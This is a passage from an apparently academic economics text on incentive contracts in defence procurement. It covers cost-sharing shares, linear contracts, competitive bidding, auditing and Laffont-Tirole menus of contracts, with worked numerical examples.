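A buyer can often remove some of the luck that the trade-off so far takes as given. In *Incentive Contracting for National Defense*, Cummins (1977) analysed defence contracts as insurance whose holder can influence the loss. He compared the ordinary incentive formula with one modified to use contingent claims, which are payments that depend on which events occur. The modified contract shared risk better and still gave the firm a suitable incentive to control its costs.

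Suppose metal prices account for three-quarters of the variance in the job with σ = 40. If the buyer pays for changes in those prices separately, the contractor faces a σ of 20 on the rest. The best share then rises from 38 percent to 71 percent, and the buyer's net gain rises from $3.85 million to $7.14 million. The contractor puts no less effort into saving metal, as long as the adjustment follows a published price and not the contractor's own spending.

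Under Holmström's general rule, adding a measurement to such a contract is useful if and only if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing measurements don't. A metal price qualifies because it helps the buyer separate the part of an overrun that came from the market from the part that came from the contractor. In Holmström's example of burglary insurance, the policyholder can prevent a break-in but cannot affect how much the burglar takes. The best policy charges a deductible for the break-in and covers the rest of the loss, because the size of the loss adds no information about the policyholder's precautions. Similarly, if a contractor could prevent some kind of accident but had no control over the repair bill, the buyer could charge the contractor a fixed amount for each accident and cover the rest of the bill.

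Economic price adjustment clauses already do this for materials. They help much less with a new weapon, where the most expensive surprises tend to be technical problems that nobody thought to name in the contract.

### Why the schedule might be a straight line

Both the simple model and Weitzman's assume that the buyer pays K + (1 − s)X, and solve for the best s. A buyer could instead pay a bonus for finishing below some cost, or change the share from one band of cost to the next. A payment linear in X is not the best choice under the simple model's assumptions, and it may not be under others.

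The economist James Mirrlees showed why in the 1970s, in a result that Holmström recounts. If effort only shifts the average of a bell curve of costs, an extremely high cost is overwhelming evidence of low effort. A buyer could therefore reimburse everything up to a very high threshold and impose an enormous penalty beyond it. By raising both the threshold and the penalty, the buyer could get as close as it liked to the result it would get by observing effort directly. The contract that Gordon Rule objected to had roughly this shape, nearly flat for ordinary overruns and then suddenly steep, although its penalty was only the loss of further reimbursement.

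Such a scheme fails if the contractor can track its costs during the job and adjust its effort. Suppose a three-year job carries a $3 million bonus for finishing below $100 million. If costs after two years point to a total of $115 million, the bonus is out of reach, and if they point to $85 million, it is safe. In both cases the bonus gives the contractor no reason to save. A contractor that instead keeps 30 percent of any saving gains 30 cents from each dollar saved at every stage. Holmström makes the same point about salespeople on monthly bonuses, who push sales into the next month when the current target is out of reach or already met.

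Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, proved this formally. Their agent acts repeatedly over a period and can adjust its effort at any time in response to results so far. The principal, here the buyer, may base payment on the whole history, but the best schedule depends only on totals and is linear in them. If the principal can observe only an aggregate such as cost, the best schedule is linear in that aggregate. The solution is the same as in a one-period problem where effort shifts the average of a bell curve and the principal must use a linear contract. That problem is the simple model above, so the theorem justifies the model's assumption of a linear contract.

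The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must have constant risk aversion, so that gains or losses early in the job don't change its attitude to later risks, and its effort must cost it money rather than cause some other hardship. It can control the average rate at which costs accumulate but not the size of the shocks, which must be small and frequent. Each stage of the job must also resemble the one before. A long production run of similar units fits these assumptions reasonably well, but developing a new missile doesn't, because one failed test can add a year and the contractor learns what the work involves as it goes.

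Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, argues that this result comes from the repetition and the constant risk aversion, and that robustness in the ordinary sense plays little part. He instead justifies linear contracts with a principal who knows only some of the things the agent could do, has no idea how likely the others are, and judges each contract by its worst possible result. The contract with the best guaranteed result is then linear.

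In Carroll's illustration, the agent receives a third of output, and the principal knows of one action that would earn the agent an expected 400 after its costs. The agent may have other actions unknown to the principal, but it will choose one only if it expects to earn at least 400 from it. The principal receives two dollars for each dollar the agent is paid, so its expected payoff is at least 800. Under a nonlinear contract, the two parties' payoffs are less closely linked, and the agent may have an unknown action that benefits it at the principal's expense.

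The best share in this model is the square root of the ratio of the known action's cost to its expected output. The model applies to procurement if output means the amount by which cost falls below some maximum. If the buyer knows of a method that would save $10 million for $400,000 of effort, the best share to give the contractor is the square root of 0.04, or 20 percent. The contractor can earn $1.6 million after effort by using this method. The buyer keeps four dollars for every dollar it pays the contractor, so it is guaranteed an expected gain of at least $6.4 million.

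Carroll's assumptions differ from Holmstrom and Milgrom's. Both parties are indifferent to risk. The set of unknown actions must be rich, meaning that the principal cannot rule out actions very different from the ones it knows. The agent also has limited liability, so its pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum. Without limited liability, Carroll notes, the principal would do best to sell the enterprise to the agent for a fixed sum, which in procurement means a fixed price.

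He also warns against using his theorem to defend models that assume full knowledge of the agent's options and then consider only linear contracts. The simple model is one of these. His best share and the simple model's best share are solutions to different problems, and the 20 percent in the example does not depend on risk aversion.

Actual incentive contracts are only partly linear, and the bends create the gaming risks discussed in both papers. A CPIF contractor whose fee has fallen to the minimum loses nothing by charging more hours to the job, so it would gain by moving hours there from a fixed-price contract. An FPIF contractor past its point of total assumption has the opposite motive, because it saves the full cost of every hour it can charge elsewhere. The buyer accepts these bends to limit price or profit, and needs to audit more carefully as a result.

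### Large contractors and low shares

The large firms that do much of the Pentagon's work are the hardest test of the risk-effort model. A loss that would cripple a small company is minor for a large one, and its shareholders can spread the remaining risk by owning stock in other companies. If r = 0.02 describes a firm worth $100 million, a firm worth $50 billion with the same attitude to proportional losses has an r of 0.00004. Its best share on the job with σ = 40 is 99.7 percent. A best share of 20 percent would require a σ of about $1.4 billion on a job with an expected cost of roughly $120 million.

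Risk matters more when the contract is large relative to the firm. On a $12 billion programme, 100 times the size of the original job, with savings and uncertainty scaled up in proportion, the $50 billion firm's best share falls to 76 percent. Even though costs on such a programme could easily be a third higher or lower than expected, that share is still much closer to a fixed price than to the 20 or 30 percent that buyers have often written into contracts. *Risk sharing in procurement* (2019) finds that a fixed price is never optimal when both sides are risk-averse and the contractor knows more about its costs than the buyer does, but in the simple model a share just under 100 percent would be consistent with that result.

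Cross's estimate of what contractors charged for accepting a 20 percent share, which comes to $2.5 million on a $100 million contract, seems to support much greater risk aversion. If the whole charge were a risk premium, rσ² would be 125, and the best share with k = 0.05 would be only 14 percent.

But a contractor that is indifferent to risk would ask for the same $2.5 million if it expected to overrun the target by 12.5 percent, since it would bear a fifth of the overrun. That forecast is hardly pessimistic given the overruns that Peck and Scherer found, so the payment may have made up for low targets more than for uncertainty. Managers whose careers depend on one programme may also be more cautious than their shareholders. Their caution could account for some of the payment, but it is doubtful that it alone explains a share of 20 percent.

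Low shares therefore need another explanation. Competition among bidders and a contractor's private knowledge of its costs can both favour a share below 1 even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Limited liability can too, as Carroll's model shows, though this explanation fits a small firm that would go bankrupt better than a large one that could absorb the loss.

A further reason is that audited cost is an imperfect measure of what the buyer cares about. Holmström considers an agent who can raise its measured performance in two ways, only one of which benefits the principal. A contractor, for instance, can find a cheaper way to do the work, or it can find a way to book the same hours to another contract. Suppose real savings cost it ke²/2 in effort, as before, and an amount a of purely accounting savings costs it ma²/2. It will pursue both until each stops paying, so e = s/k and a = s/m.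 The second kind of effort is wasted, and the buyer ends up paying for it through K. Leaving out risk altogether, the best share is

s* = m/(m + k)

The best share is 50 percent if accounting savings are as easy to produce as real ones, and 20 percent if they are four times as easy. Even a contractor that is indifferent to risk should then have a low share, which the risk-effort model could not justify.

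The problem is worse if the contractor can save money by neglecting something the buyer values but cannot measure, such as reliability ten years after delivery. Holmström shows that when two tasks compete for the same effort, weakening the reward for the measured task indirectly encourages the other. If the unmeasured task is essential and every hour spent on one task is taken from the other, it is best to offer no incentive on the measured task. He mentions cost as a measure that employees can control but that is often poorly aligned with the value they create. A buyer worried about quality might therefore set the contractor's share at 20 percent, even if the contractor could comfortably bear the whole overrun.

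## Cost sharing when contractors compete: McAfee and McMillan

In the models so far, the buyer has already chosen a contractor. If several firms want the job, the buyer can make them bid for it, and the bidding creates a reason to share cost even with a contractor that doesn't mind risk. McAfee and McMillan (1986), in *Bidding for Contracts*, asked what cost share a government should announce when firms submit sealed bids and only one can win.

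Blott, Boardman and colleagues (2015), in *Auction and Game Theory Based Recommendations for DOD Acquisitions*, set out how the model works. Each firm has its own expected cost for the job. The final cost is that amount, plus surprises that nobody can predict, less whatever the winner saves through effort that the government cannot observe. The government is indifferent to risk and wants the lowest expected payment. Under an incentive contract it pays

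payment = b + (1 − s)(X − b)

where b is the winning bid. The bid therefore serves as the target cost. If a firm wins with a bid of $110 million, the work costs $120 million and the contractor's share, s, is 0.5, the government pays $115 million. This is still the linear contract K + (1 − s)X, with K equal to s times the bid. The government fixes s in advance and the bidding determines K. The model has no ceiling price and no limits on the fee, so it does not distinguish FPI contracts from CPIF contracts.

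In choosing s, the government still weighs effort, which a high share encourages, against insurance, which a low share provides. Competition adds a reason to favour a low share, which reduces the winner's rent. Suppose the two cheapest firms expect costs of $115 million and $120 million. Under a fixed price, the cheaper firm only has to undercut its rival, so it can keep nearly all of its $5 million advantage as profit. Under a 50/50 share, the firms' lowest acceptable bids are still $5 million apart, but each extra dollar on the winning bid adds only 50 cents to the payment. The cheaper firm can then gain at most $2.5 million from its advantage, so its rent falls by half.

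### How much difference the bidders make

Adding bidders to the simple model of effort and risk shows roughly how large this effect is. The auction in this illustration is simpler than McAfee and McMillan's. The lowest bidder wins, but the payment formula uses the second-lowest bid. A firm's bid then affects only whether it wins, so the firm does best to bid the lowest figure it would accept.

A firm with expected cost c before any effort will save s/k if it wins. After allowing for the cost of effort and the risk premium, it breaks even with a bid of

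b = c − s/(2k) + rsσ²/2

The last two terms are the same for every firm, so the bids differ by exactly as much as the costs do, and the cheapest firm wins. Its rent is s times the gap between the two lowest costs. If G is the average size of that gap, the buyer's expected payment is

lowest c − s/k + s²/(2k) + rs²σ²/2 + sG

The share that minimises this payment is

s* = (1 − kG)/(1 + rkσ²)

The only change from the formula without bidders is the term kG. The table below assumes that each firm's expected cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $110 million and $130 million, with k = 0.05 and r = 0.02 as before. With n bidders, G is then 20/(n + 1).

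| Bidders | G | Best share, no risk aversion | Best share, σ = 10 | Expected payment at that share | Expected payment at a fixed price, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6.7m | 0.67 | 0.61 | $112.6m | $114.3m |
| 3 | $5.0m | 0.75 | 0.68 | $109.9m | $111.0m |
| 5 | $3.3m | 0.83 | 0.76 | $107.0m | $107.7m |
| 9 | $2.0m | 0.90 | 0.82 | $104.6m | $105.0m |
| 19 | $1.0m | 0.95 | 0.86 | $102.8m | $103.0m |

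With more bidders, the winner has a smaller advantage over its closest rival, so the buyer has less rent to recover and can offer a stronger incentive. When σ is 40, risk matters more than competition, and going from three bidders to nine raises the best share only from 0.29 to 0.35.

The number of bidders matters more to the buyer than the exact cost share. With three bidders, choosing the best share instead of a fixed price saves $1.1 million. Adding six more bidders would save $6 million even under a fixed price. Half of that saving comes from the winner having lower costs, and half from it earning a smaller rent.

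Low bids are a poor guide to which share is best. Blott and colleagues report that, other things equal, bids fall as the government reimburses more of the cost. But firms also make less effort to cut costs, and in the illustration this raises the bid by more than the reimbursement lowers it. A firm with an expected cost of $115 million bids $106 million under a fixed price and $110.5 million under a 50/50 share, because it plans to save $10 million less under the share. If its closest rival's cost is $120 million, the buyer still expects to pay less under the 50/50 share, $110.25 million compared with $111 million under the fixed price.

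### Never cost-plus, sometimes a fixed price

McAfee and McMillan conclude that the best linear contract is usually an incentive contract, can be a fixed-price contract, and is never cost-plus. Under cost-plus, s is zero, so the bid drops out of the payment formula and the government pays X. Any firm could then bid one dollar without losing anything, so the government can't use the bids to identify the cheapest firm and does no better than choosing at random. In the illustration, a firm chosen at random has an expected cost of $120 million, while the cheapest of three has an expected cost of $115 million. The winner also has no reason to make any effort to reduce its costs.

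Even a tiny contractor share would in theory let the buyer select the lowest-cost firm again, because a firm that bid too low would lose money. With three bidders, raising the share from zero to 1 percent is worth about $5.1 million to the buyer, and the next percentage point only about $150,000. Real firms might not bid so carefully when the lowest-cost firm expects a rent of just $50,000, but the calculation shows why full reimbursement is a special case rather than just the weakest incentive contract.

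At the other extreme, the share in the illustration is exactly 1, a fixed price, only if the two cheapest firms have the same expected cost and the winner needs no risk premium. A fixed price can still be sensible when those conditions don't hold exactly. With 19 bidders that are indifferent to risk, the best share of 0.95 saves the buyer only $25,000 compared with a fixed price, which would barely cover the cost of the audit. McAfee and McMillan's optimal contract always reimburses some of an overrun when firms are risk-averse and their costs differ, but they also allow for cases in which a fixed price is best. *Essays on Asymmetric Information in Government Contracting* (West, 1992) omits those cases when it describes their contract as always reimbursing some of an overrun.

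Competition partly explains the low shares that large defence contractors have received. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, a share of 20 percent requires G to be $16 million when k is 0.05. With two bidders, their possible costs would have to range over $48 million on a job of about $120 million. Firms proposing rival designs for a new missile might differ by that much, but two shipyards working from the same drawings probably wouldn't. A share that low would make sense for the shipyards only if savings were so hard to find that a strong incentive would achieve little anyway.

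Cost-plus contracts are common in practice, even though McAfee and McMillan find that they are never optimal. Barbosa (2009), in *Free-Riding in Procurement Design*, cites studies that found them in 43 percent of private US building construction contracts and 24 percent of French urban transport contracts. He attributes this to contractors that work for several buyers. A bus operator that finds a better repair method in Lyon can also use it in Nice, so the buyer in Lyon bears the full cost of a strong incentive but receives only part of the benefit. Each buyer therefore offers a weaker incentive than the buyers would choose together. Barbosa concludes that a law requiring fixed prices can help when one contractor serves enough buyers.

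The economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis, whose work Barbosa discusses, recommend the opposite. They argue that buyers choose cost-plus because it is easier to adjust when the work changes, and that US agencies should not have to use competitive fixed-price contracts. Their explanation seems more convincing for construction, where design changes are routine. Barbosa shows that a few firms hold large parts of both markets, but he acknowledges that few studies have tested whether savings carry over from one job to another. McAfee and McMillan's result also assumes a well-defined job and a buyer that relies on bids to find the cheapest firm, so a client who picks a builder by reputation loses less if the contract makes the bids meaningless.

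### A share that depends on the bid

In McAfee and McMillan's model, the government announces the same cost share for every firm. Laffont and Tirole's *Auctioning Incentive Contracts* (1985, published in a journal in 1987) lets the share depend on the winner's announced cost. Each firm announces an expected cost, and the winner receives a linear contract. A winner that announces a lower cost bears a larger share of any overrun and receives a larger fixed payment. The fixed payment also rises with the second-lowest announcement.

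A firm that exaggerates its cost therefore gets a contract with a weaker incentive. This is unattractive to a cheap firm, which profits most from keeping what it saves. In the illustration, with firms that are indifferent to risk, the best schedule turns out to be

s = 1 − k × (announced cost − 110)

A firm that announces $110 million gets a fixed price, one that announces $115 million gets a share of 0.75, and one that announces $120 million gets a share of 0.5. A firm at the top of the range, $130 million, would get full reimbursement. This is consistent with the "never cost-plus" result because the announcements still affect who wins and what the other firms would be paid.

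As West explains, competition in this model reduces what the buyer pays but leaves the schedule unchanged, so a firm with a given cost faces the same incentive however many firms bid. A lone firm with a cost of $115 million could claim any cost up to $130 million, and the buyer would have to leave it a rent of about $5.6 million to get it to report truthfully. If a rival announces $120 million, the firm gains nothing from claiming more than that, and its rent falls to about $3.1 million. More bidders still raise the share that the winner bears on average, because the winner is more likely to have a low cost.

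McAfee and McMillan (1987), in *Competition for Agency Contracts*, reached a similar conclusion for agents who are paid according to output. When all parties are indifferent to risk, the best contract is linear in many circumstances, and more able agents keep a larger share of what they add.

West notes that the share in a typical incentive contract does not vary with the cost that the firm reports. Using a single share may cost the buyer little. With three bidders in the illustration, the winner's average share under the schedule is 0.75, equal to the best single share, and the buyer saves only $375,000 by letting the share vary. A contracting officer could reasonably decide that this saving is not worth the trouble of explaining the schedule to the bidders.

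### Few bidders

All of these results depend on competition among contractors, which government buyers often lack. West reports that 42 percent of US defence procurement spending in 1988 went to firms chosen without competition. Kang and Miller, in *Winning by Default*, note that federal contracts rarely attract many bids and often attract only one.

In West's own model, where bidders are indifferent to risk, the government should reimburse more of the cost when there are fewer bidders and when their expected costs are more spread out. The illustration leads to the same result, since both changes raise G. With a single bidder, however, no second bid limits the price, and the buyer must find another way to learn what the work should cost.

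Kang and Miller's explanation for the lack of bids casts some doubt on the illustration's large gains from extra bidders. Using data on federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications, they estimated a model in which the buyer pays to find each seller and then negotiates terms. The agency's ability to extract rents from the sellers it already had made extra sellers much less valuable. The sellers were also fairly similar once Kang and Miller allowed for the observed features of each project. Similar sellers mean a small G, which makes both extra bidders and cost sharing less valuable.

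American purchasing law creates a practical difficulty. When Blott and colleagues wrote in 2015, the FAR allowed sealed bidding only for firm-fixed-price contracts and fixed-price contracts with economic price adjustment. An agency that wanted an incentive contract had to negotiate it, and could weigh past performance and technical merit as well as cost. Firms still competed on cost, but the firm with the lowest proposed cost did not automatically win.

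### Costs that are the same for everyone

In *Government procurement and international trade*, McAfee and McMillan assume that each firm can predict its own cost of supply, but that neither its rivals nor the government can observe it. They point out that a government that knew these costs would not need sealed bids, because it could order directly from the cheapest supplier. In their 1986 model, too, each firm's expected cost is private information.

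For a new weapon or a tunnel, much of the uncertainty is common to all the firms, since hard rock would raise the cost for any of them. Suppose a job will cost $115 million whoever does it, and three firms estimate $105 million, $115 million and $125 million. The firm with the lowest estimate is likely to win because it has underestimated the cost the most, which economists call the winner's curse. Experienced firms raise their bids to allow for this, but inexperienced firms do not and lose money.

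Cost sharing helps whether the firms' costs are common or private. A firm that bids $10 million too low because of a bad estimate loses $10 million under a fixed price but $5 million under a 50/50 share, so a cautious firm has less reason to raise its bid. If the work costs the same whoever does it, the buyer loses nothing through its choice of firm, and the only remaining objection to full reimbursement is that the firm makes less effort to control costs. Most real jobs probably combine common and private costs, so the choice of firm still matters, though less than it does in McAfee and McMillan's model.

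### Bids that are too low

A firm may also bid below cost on purpose, perhaps because it expects to make the money back on later orders. This costs the firm less when its share of overruns is low. Suppose winning a development contract is worth an extra $3 million in later profits. Under a fixed price, the firm can cut its bid by $3 million. With a share of 20 percent, it can cut the bid by $15 million, because each dollar off the bid reduces its payment by only 20 cents. The buyer pays $3 million less in both cases, but in the second the recorded overrun is $15 million larger. Part of the large overruns on contracts with low shares may therefore result from low bids rather than inefficient work.

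In McAfee and McMillan's model, a winner that bid too low still works as hard as any other, because each dollar it saves is worth s dollars to it whatever it bid. This is less plausible if the firm can abandon the job or recover its losses by doing worse work. *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* analyses firms that bid low to win and then cut back on effort. Competition reduces the rent of efficient firms but makes this problem worse, so the buyer may do best to limit the number of bidders or sometimes to award the project to a less efficient firm. The illustration's conclusion that more bidders are always better therefore may not hold for jobs where effort after the award is critical.

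McAfee and McMillan assume that the buyer can measure the contractor's costs accurately and for free. West instead assumes that audits are costly and that the buyer decides whether to audit only after seeing the contractor's cost report. A contractor with low costs will then sometimes overstate them. If the buyer could commit in advance, it would promise never to audit, because firms would expect to profit from padding their costs and would compete that profit away in their bids. Without such a commitment, the buyer has a reason to audit once the reimbursed fraction, 1 − s, is large enough.

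Costly audits can favour either a higher or a lower contractor's share. West finds that when the best contract involves no audits, the buyer should reimburse the same fraction of cost as it would if audits were free, or a smaller one. When the best contract involves occasional audits, the buyer should reimburse a larger fraction than if audits were free. This is probably because each audit then recovers more money, which makes the threat of an audit more believable and leads the contractor to pad its costs less often.

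## Private knowledge of cost and menus of contracts: Laffont and Tirole

A buyer with a single contractor can audit the final cost, but a low cost may mean that the job was easy or that the contractor worked hard to save money. In *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, Laffont and Tirole (1986) worked out that the buyer should offer a menu of contracts. A contractor that knows the job is cheap picks a fixed price, and one that knows it is expensive picks a cost-sharing contract.

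In 1982 David Baron and Roger Myerson studied a firm with private knowledge of a cost that it could not change. In the same year David Sappington let the firm reduce its cost, but he considered only linear contracts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel prize, credits Laffont and Tirole with dropping that restriction and asking what shape the contract should have. Their contract must meet three conditions: the firm must be willing to sign no matter what its cost turns out to be, its pay must give it a reason to make the intended effort, and it must prefer the contract meant for it to those meant for other firms.

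The model separates a contractor's effort, e, from its innate cost, c, which is what the job would cost without special effort. The buyer observes the audited cost X = c − e but neither c nor e. Both sides are indifferent to risk, so the buyer has no reason to share cost as insurance.

### A job that costs $1.6 million or $2 million

Suppose the innate cost is equally likely to be $1.6 million or $2 million, and only the contractor knows which. Saving e million dollars takes effort that the firm values at e²/2 million dollars, so a firm that keeps a share s of the savings will save s million dollars. The buyer must have the job done and wants to pay as little as possible on average.

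A buyer that knew the innate cost would offer a fixed price of $1.1 million for the cheap job and $1.5 million for the expensive one. Either way, the firm would save $1 million through effort worth $500,000 and break even. A buyer that doesn't know the innate cost has to choose among the other contracts in the table.

| Contract | Paid to low-cost firm | Paid to high-cost firm | Average payment | Low-cost firm's rent |
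|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | $1.60m | $2.00m | $1.80m | nil |
| One fixed price | $1.50m | $1.50m | $1.50m | $0.40m |
| One share of 0.8 | $1.44m | $1.52m | $1.48m | $0.32m |
| Menu: fixed price or a 0.6 share | $1.34m | $1.58m | $1.46m | $0.24m |
| Best possible contract | $1.26m | $1.58m | $1.42m | $0.16m |
| Buyer knows the innate cost | $1.10m | $1.50m | $1.30m | nil |

A single fixed price has to be $1.5 million, or the high-cost firm would refuse it. The low-cost firm then keeps its whole $400,000 cost advantage as rent. Lowering the share from 1 to 0.8 cuts that rent by a fifth, or $80,000, which saves the buyer $40,000 on average because the firm has low costs half the time. The weaker incentive wastes only $20,000, because the last savings under a fixed price were barely worth the effort. The buyer gains $20,000 overall, even though everyone in the example is risk-neutral.

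The buyer can do better by offering a menu of two contracts. The first pays a fixed price of $1.34 million, and the second has a target cost of $1.4 million, a target profit of $180,000 and a contractor's share of 60 percent. The high-cost firm would lose $160,000 under the fixed price, so it chooses the second contract, saves $600,000 and breaks even after accounting for its effort. The low-cost firm earns $240,000 under either contract, so the buyer could add a dollar to the fixed price to make the firm prefer it. The firm's choice then reveals its cost.

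### Why the cheapest firm gets the fixed price

The high-cost firm's share affects what the buyer must pay the low-cost firm, because the low-cost firm can pretend to have high costs. At a share of s, another dollar of effort by the high-cost firm saves a dollar and costs it s dollars, a net gain of 1 − s. Raising the share also raises the low-cost firm's rent, at a rate equal to the $0.4 million gap between the two firms' costs. The two firms are equally likely, so the buyer should raise the share until 1 − s falls to 0.4, which gives a share of 0.6.

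If the chance of a low-cost firm were only 20 percent, the buyer would worry less about that firm's rent and set the high-cost firm's share at 0.9. If the chance were above about 71 percent, the buyer would reimburse the high-cost firm in full.

This trade-off doesn't apply to the low-cost firm's incentive. There is no cheaper firm to imitate it, so weakening its incentive would reduce its effort without saving any rent. It therefore gets a share of 1.

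With a whole range of possible costs, the same reasoning applies at each point. A higher share for firms with innate cost c yields more savings from those firms but gives more rent to every cheaper firm. For a buyer minimising its expected payment, with an effort cost of ke²/2 as before, the best share is

s = 1 − k × F(c)/f(c)

F(c) is the probability that the innate cost is below c, and f(c) is the probability density at c. F is zero for the firm with the lowest innate cost, so that firm gets a fixed price. Under the usual assumption that F/f rises with c, firms with higher innate costs get lower shares, until the share reaches zero.

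Laffont and Tirole's buyer is a government that objects less to rent because it counts the firm's profit as part of social welfare. It still objects somewhat, because taxes distort the economy, so raising a dollar of tax costs society 1 + λ dollars. This multiplies the second term of the formula by λ/(1 + λ). In *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, Armstrong and Sappington (2005) compare this approach with Baron and Myerson's, in which the regulator values consumers above shareholders, and find that the two lead to similar qualitative conclusions. They cite Laffont's suggestion that λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones.

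The firm's share depends heavily on λ. In the earlier illustration, k is 0.05 and innate cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between $110 million and $130 million. A buyer minimising its payment gives a $120 million firm a share of 0.5. With λ at 0.3, that firm's share is 0.88, and even the most expensive firm gets 0.77. Private knowledge of cost can therefore justify the 20 percent shares common in defence contracts much more easily if the buyer treats every dollar of rent as a loss. With λ at 0.3 and the same k, a 20 percent share would suit only a firm whose innate cost was about $69 million above the lowest possible.

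### What straight lines lose

The best possible contract in the two-cost example saves a further $40,000 by naming the exact cost each firm must reach. The buyer pays $1.26 million in total if the final cost is $600,000 and $1.58 million if it is $1.4 million. For any other final cost, the buyer pays too little to make the job worthwhile for the firm.

A low-cost firm posing as a high-cost one would then have to finish at exactly $1.4 million. That takes only $200,000 of savings and leaves the firm $160,000 after the cost of its effort, so the buyer has to offer it a rent of only $160,000 for reaching the lower cost. Under the straight line with a 0.6 share, the same firm would go on to cut the cost to $1 million, keep 60 cents of each extra dollar saved and end up with $240,000. The line therefore adds $80,000 to the low-cost firm's rent, and the buyer faces such a firm half the time, which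 accounts for the $40,000.

The loss shrinks quickly as the possible costs get closer together, because a firm that imitates another then gains little by departing from the other firm's cost. The extra rent at each step is half the square of the gap between neighbouring costs. With a single gap of 0.4, the extra rent is 0.08. If the range from 1.6 to 2.0 contains ten gaps of 0.04, the extra rent adds up to 0.008 for the lowest-cost firm. With a continuous range of costs, the extra rent disappears.

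Errors in forecasting or accounting would also make the exact-cost contract fail, which is why Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) call it "knife-edged" in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, a survey that Tirole co-wrote. A high-cost firm that aimed for $1.4 million and came in at $1.41 million would be ruined through no fault of its own, whereas under a straight-line contract it would lose $6,000.

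The two-cost example also shows the value of observing cost. Without an audit, a buyer that needs the job done can only offer the fixed price of $1.5 million. With an audit, it can use linear contracts and pay $1.46 million, so auditing is worthwhile only if it costs no more than $40,000 on average. The menu requires an audit only when the firm chooses the cost-sharing contract, so each audit could cost up to $80,000.

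### From a curve to a menu

In the illustration with costs between $110 million and $130 million, suppose there is a single contractor and nobody minds risk. The formula gives the same shares as Laffont and Tirole's auction schedule. A buyer could achieve them with one curved payment rule, reimbursing the final cost X and adding a fee, in millions of dollars, of

fee = (130 − X)²/80

The fee is $20 million at a final cost of $90 million, $5 million at $110 million and nothing at $130 million. The rule is convex, so the fee falls steeply at first and then levels off as the final cost rises.

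The buyer can replace the curve with its tangents, the straight lines that each touch it at one point. At a cost of $110 million, the fee on the curve is $5 million and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar of cost, so the tangent there is an ordinary incentive contract with a target cost of $110 million, a target fee of $5 million and a 50/50 share. At $90 million, the fee falls by a full dollar for each extra dollar of cost, so the tangent is a fixed-price contract at $110 million.

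| Innate cost | Target cost | Target fee | Contractor's share | Contractor's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110m | $90m | $20.00m | 1 | $10.0m |
| $115m | $100m | $11.25m | 0.75 | $5.6m |
| $120m | $110m | $5.00m | 0.50 | $2.5m |
| $125m | $120m | $1.25m | 0.25 | $0.6m |
| $130m | $130m | nil | 0 | nil |

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so at any final cost a firm receives no more from any line on the menu than from the curve, and it receives exactly the same from the line that touches the curve there. The firm therefore plans the same cost whether the buyer offers the curve or the menu. For example, a firm with an innate cost of $120 million earns $2.5 million on its own line, but would earn about $1.9 million on the line with a 0.75 share and nothing under the fixed price.

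When luck affects the cost, the menu is better for the buyer than the curve. Suppose the $120 million firm plans to finish at $110 million but is equally likely to end up at $100 million or $120 million. Under the curve, its fee would be $11.25 million or $1.25 million, an average of $6.25 million. Under its straight line from the menu, the fee would be $10 million or nothing, an average of $5 million. The firm chooses its line before it knows how luck will affect its cost, so the buyer pays $1.25 million less on average.

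The target costs on this menu are well below what the firms would spend without an incentive. If a buyer instead set each target at the firm's innate cost and kept the same fees and shares, it would overpay every firm except the most expensive one. The $120 million firm, for example, would receive an extra $5 million.

### Where the result stops

*Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) states that this substitution requires the fee to be decreasing and convex in the project's cost. If part of the curve is concave, its tangents there pay more than the curve does at neighbouring costs, and firms will choose lines that the buyer didn't intend for them. If the firm is risk-averse, a menu of straight lines is no longer the best contract in general. In their 1993 book, Laffont and Tirole modestly described their result as "defining a class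 of environments in which one can conveniently work with linear schemes".

Evans studies firms that could earn more elsewhere if their costs are low. A drug company can supply Australia's public pharmaceutical scheme or sell privately, and an arms maker that takes one contract gives up work in other markets. The buyer has to match the profits the firm could earn elsewhere. A high-cost firm may then pretend to have low costs to claim compensation for opportunities it doesn't have, while a low-cost firm is still tempted to exaggerate its costs.

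Linear contracts still work with this complication if the outside profit drops quickly as cost rises and then levels off, within a limit that Evans derives. They fail if it drops slowly at first and then faster. A procurement office is unlikely to know which pattern a contractor's export profit follows.

### How much a short menu gives up

No contracting officer will offer a continuous range of contracts. *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) therefore considers a menu with only two items, a fixed price and full reimbursement. If all innate costs in the range are equally likely, this menu achieves at least three-quarters of the gain that the best possible contract achieves over full reimbursement.

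The illustration is exactly at that minimum. Full reimbursement costs the buyer $120 million on average, and the complete menu costs $116.7 million. With the short menu, the best fixed price is $110 million. Firms with innate costs of up to $120 million accept it and the rest choose reimbursement, so the average payment is $117.5 million. The short menu therefore saves the buyer $2.5 million of a possible $3.3 million.

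A single 50/50 contract offered to every firm also costs $117.5 million in this case, so offering a choice between a fixed price and reimbursement saves the buyer nothing more. The choice becomes valuable when the buyer knows less about the firm's innate cost. If that cost could be anywhere from $110 million to $150 million, any single contract under which the firm bears a positive share of overruns would have to be so generous to the highest-cost firm that the buyer would do better with full reimbursement. Rogerson's pair still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain, because high-cost firms can take reimbursement without raising the fixed price for everyone else.

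Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, tested how far the three-quarters figure depends on all costs being equally likely. When low costs are more likely, the pair of contracts secures more of the gain, and can secure 98 percent. When the range of costs is wide and high costs are much more likely, it can secure far less. The share is below 20 percent in one of their cases and falls to zero in the limit. A firm makes full effort if it accepts the fixed price and none if it refuses. To get any savings from high-cost firms, the buyer must therefore set a price that gives large rents to low-cost firms.

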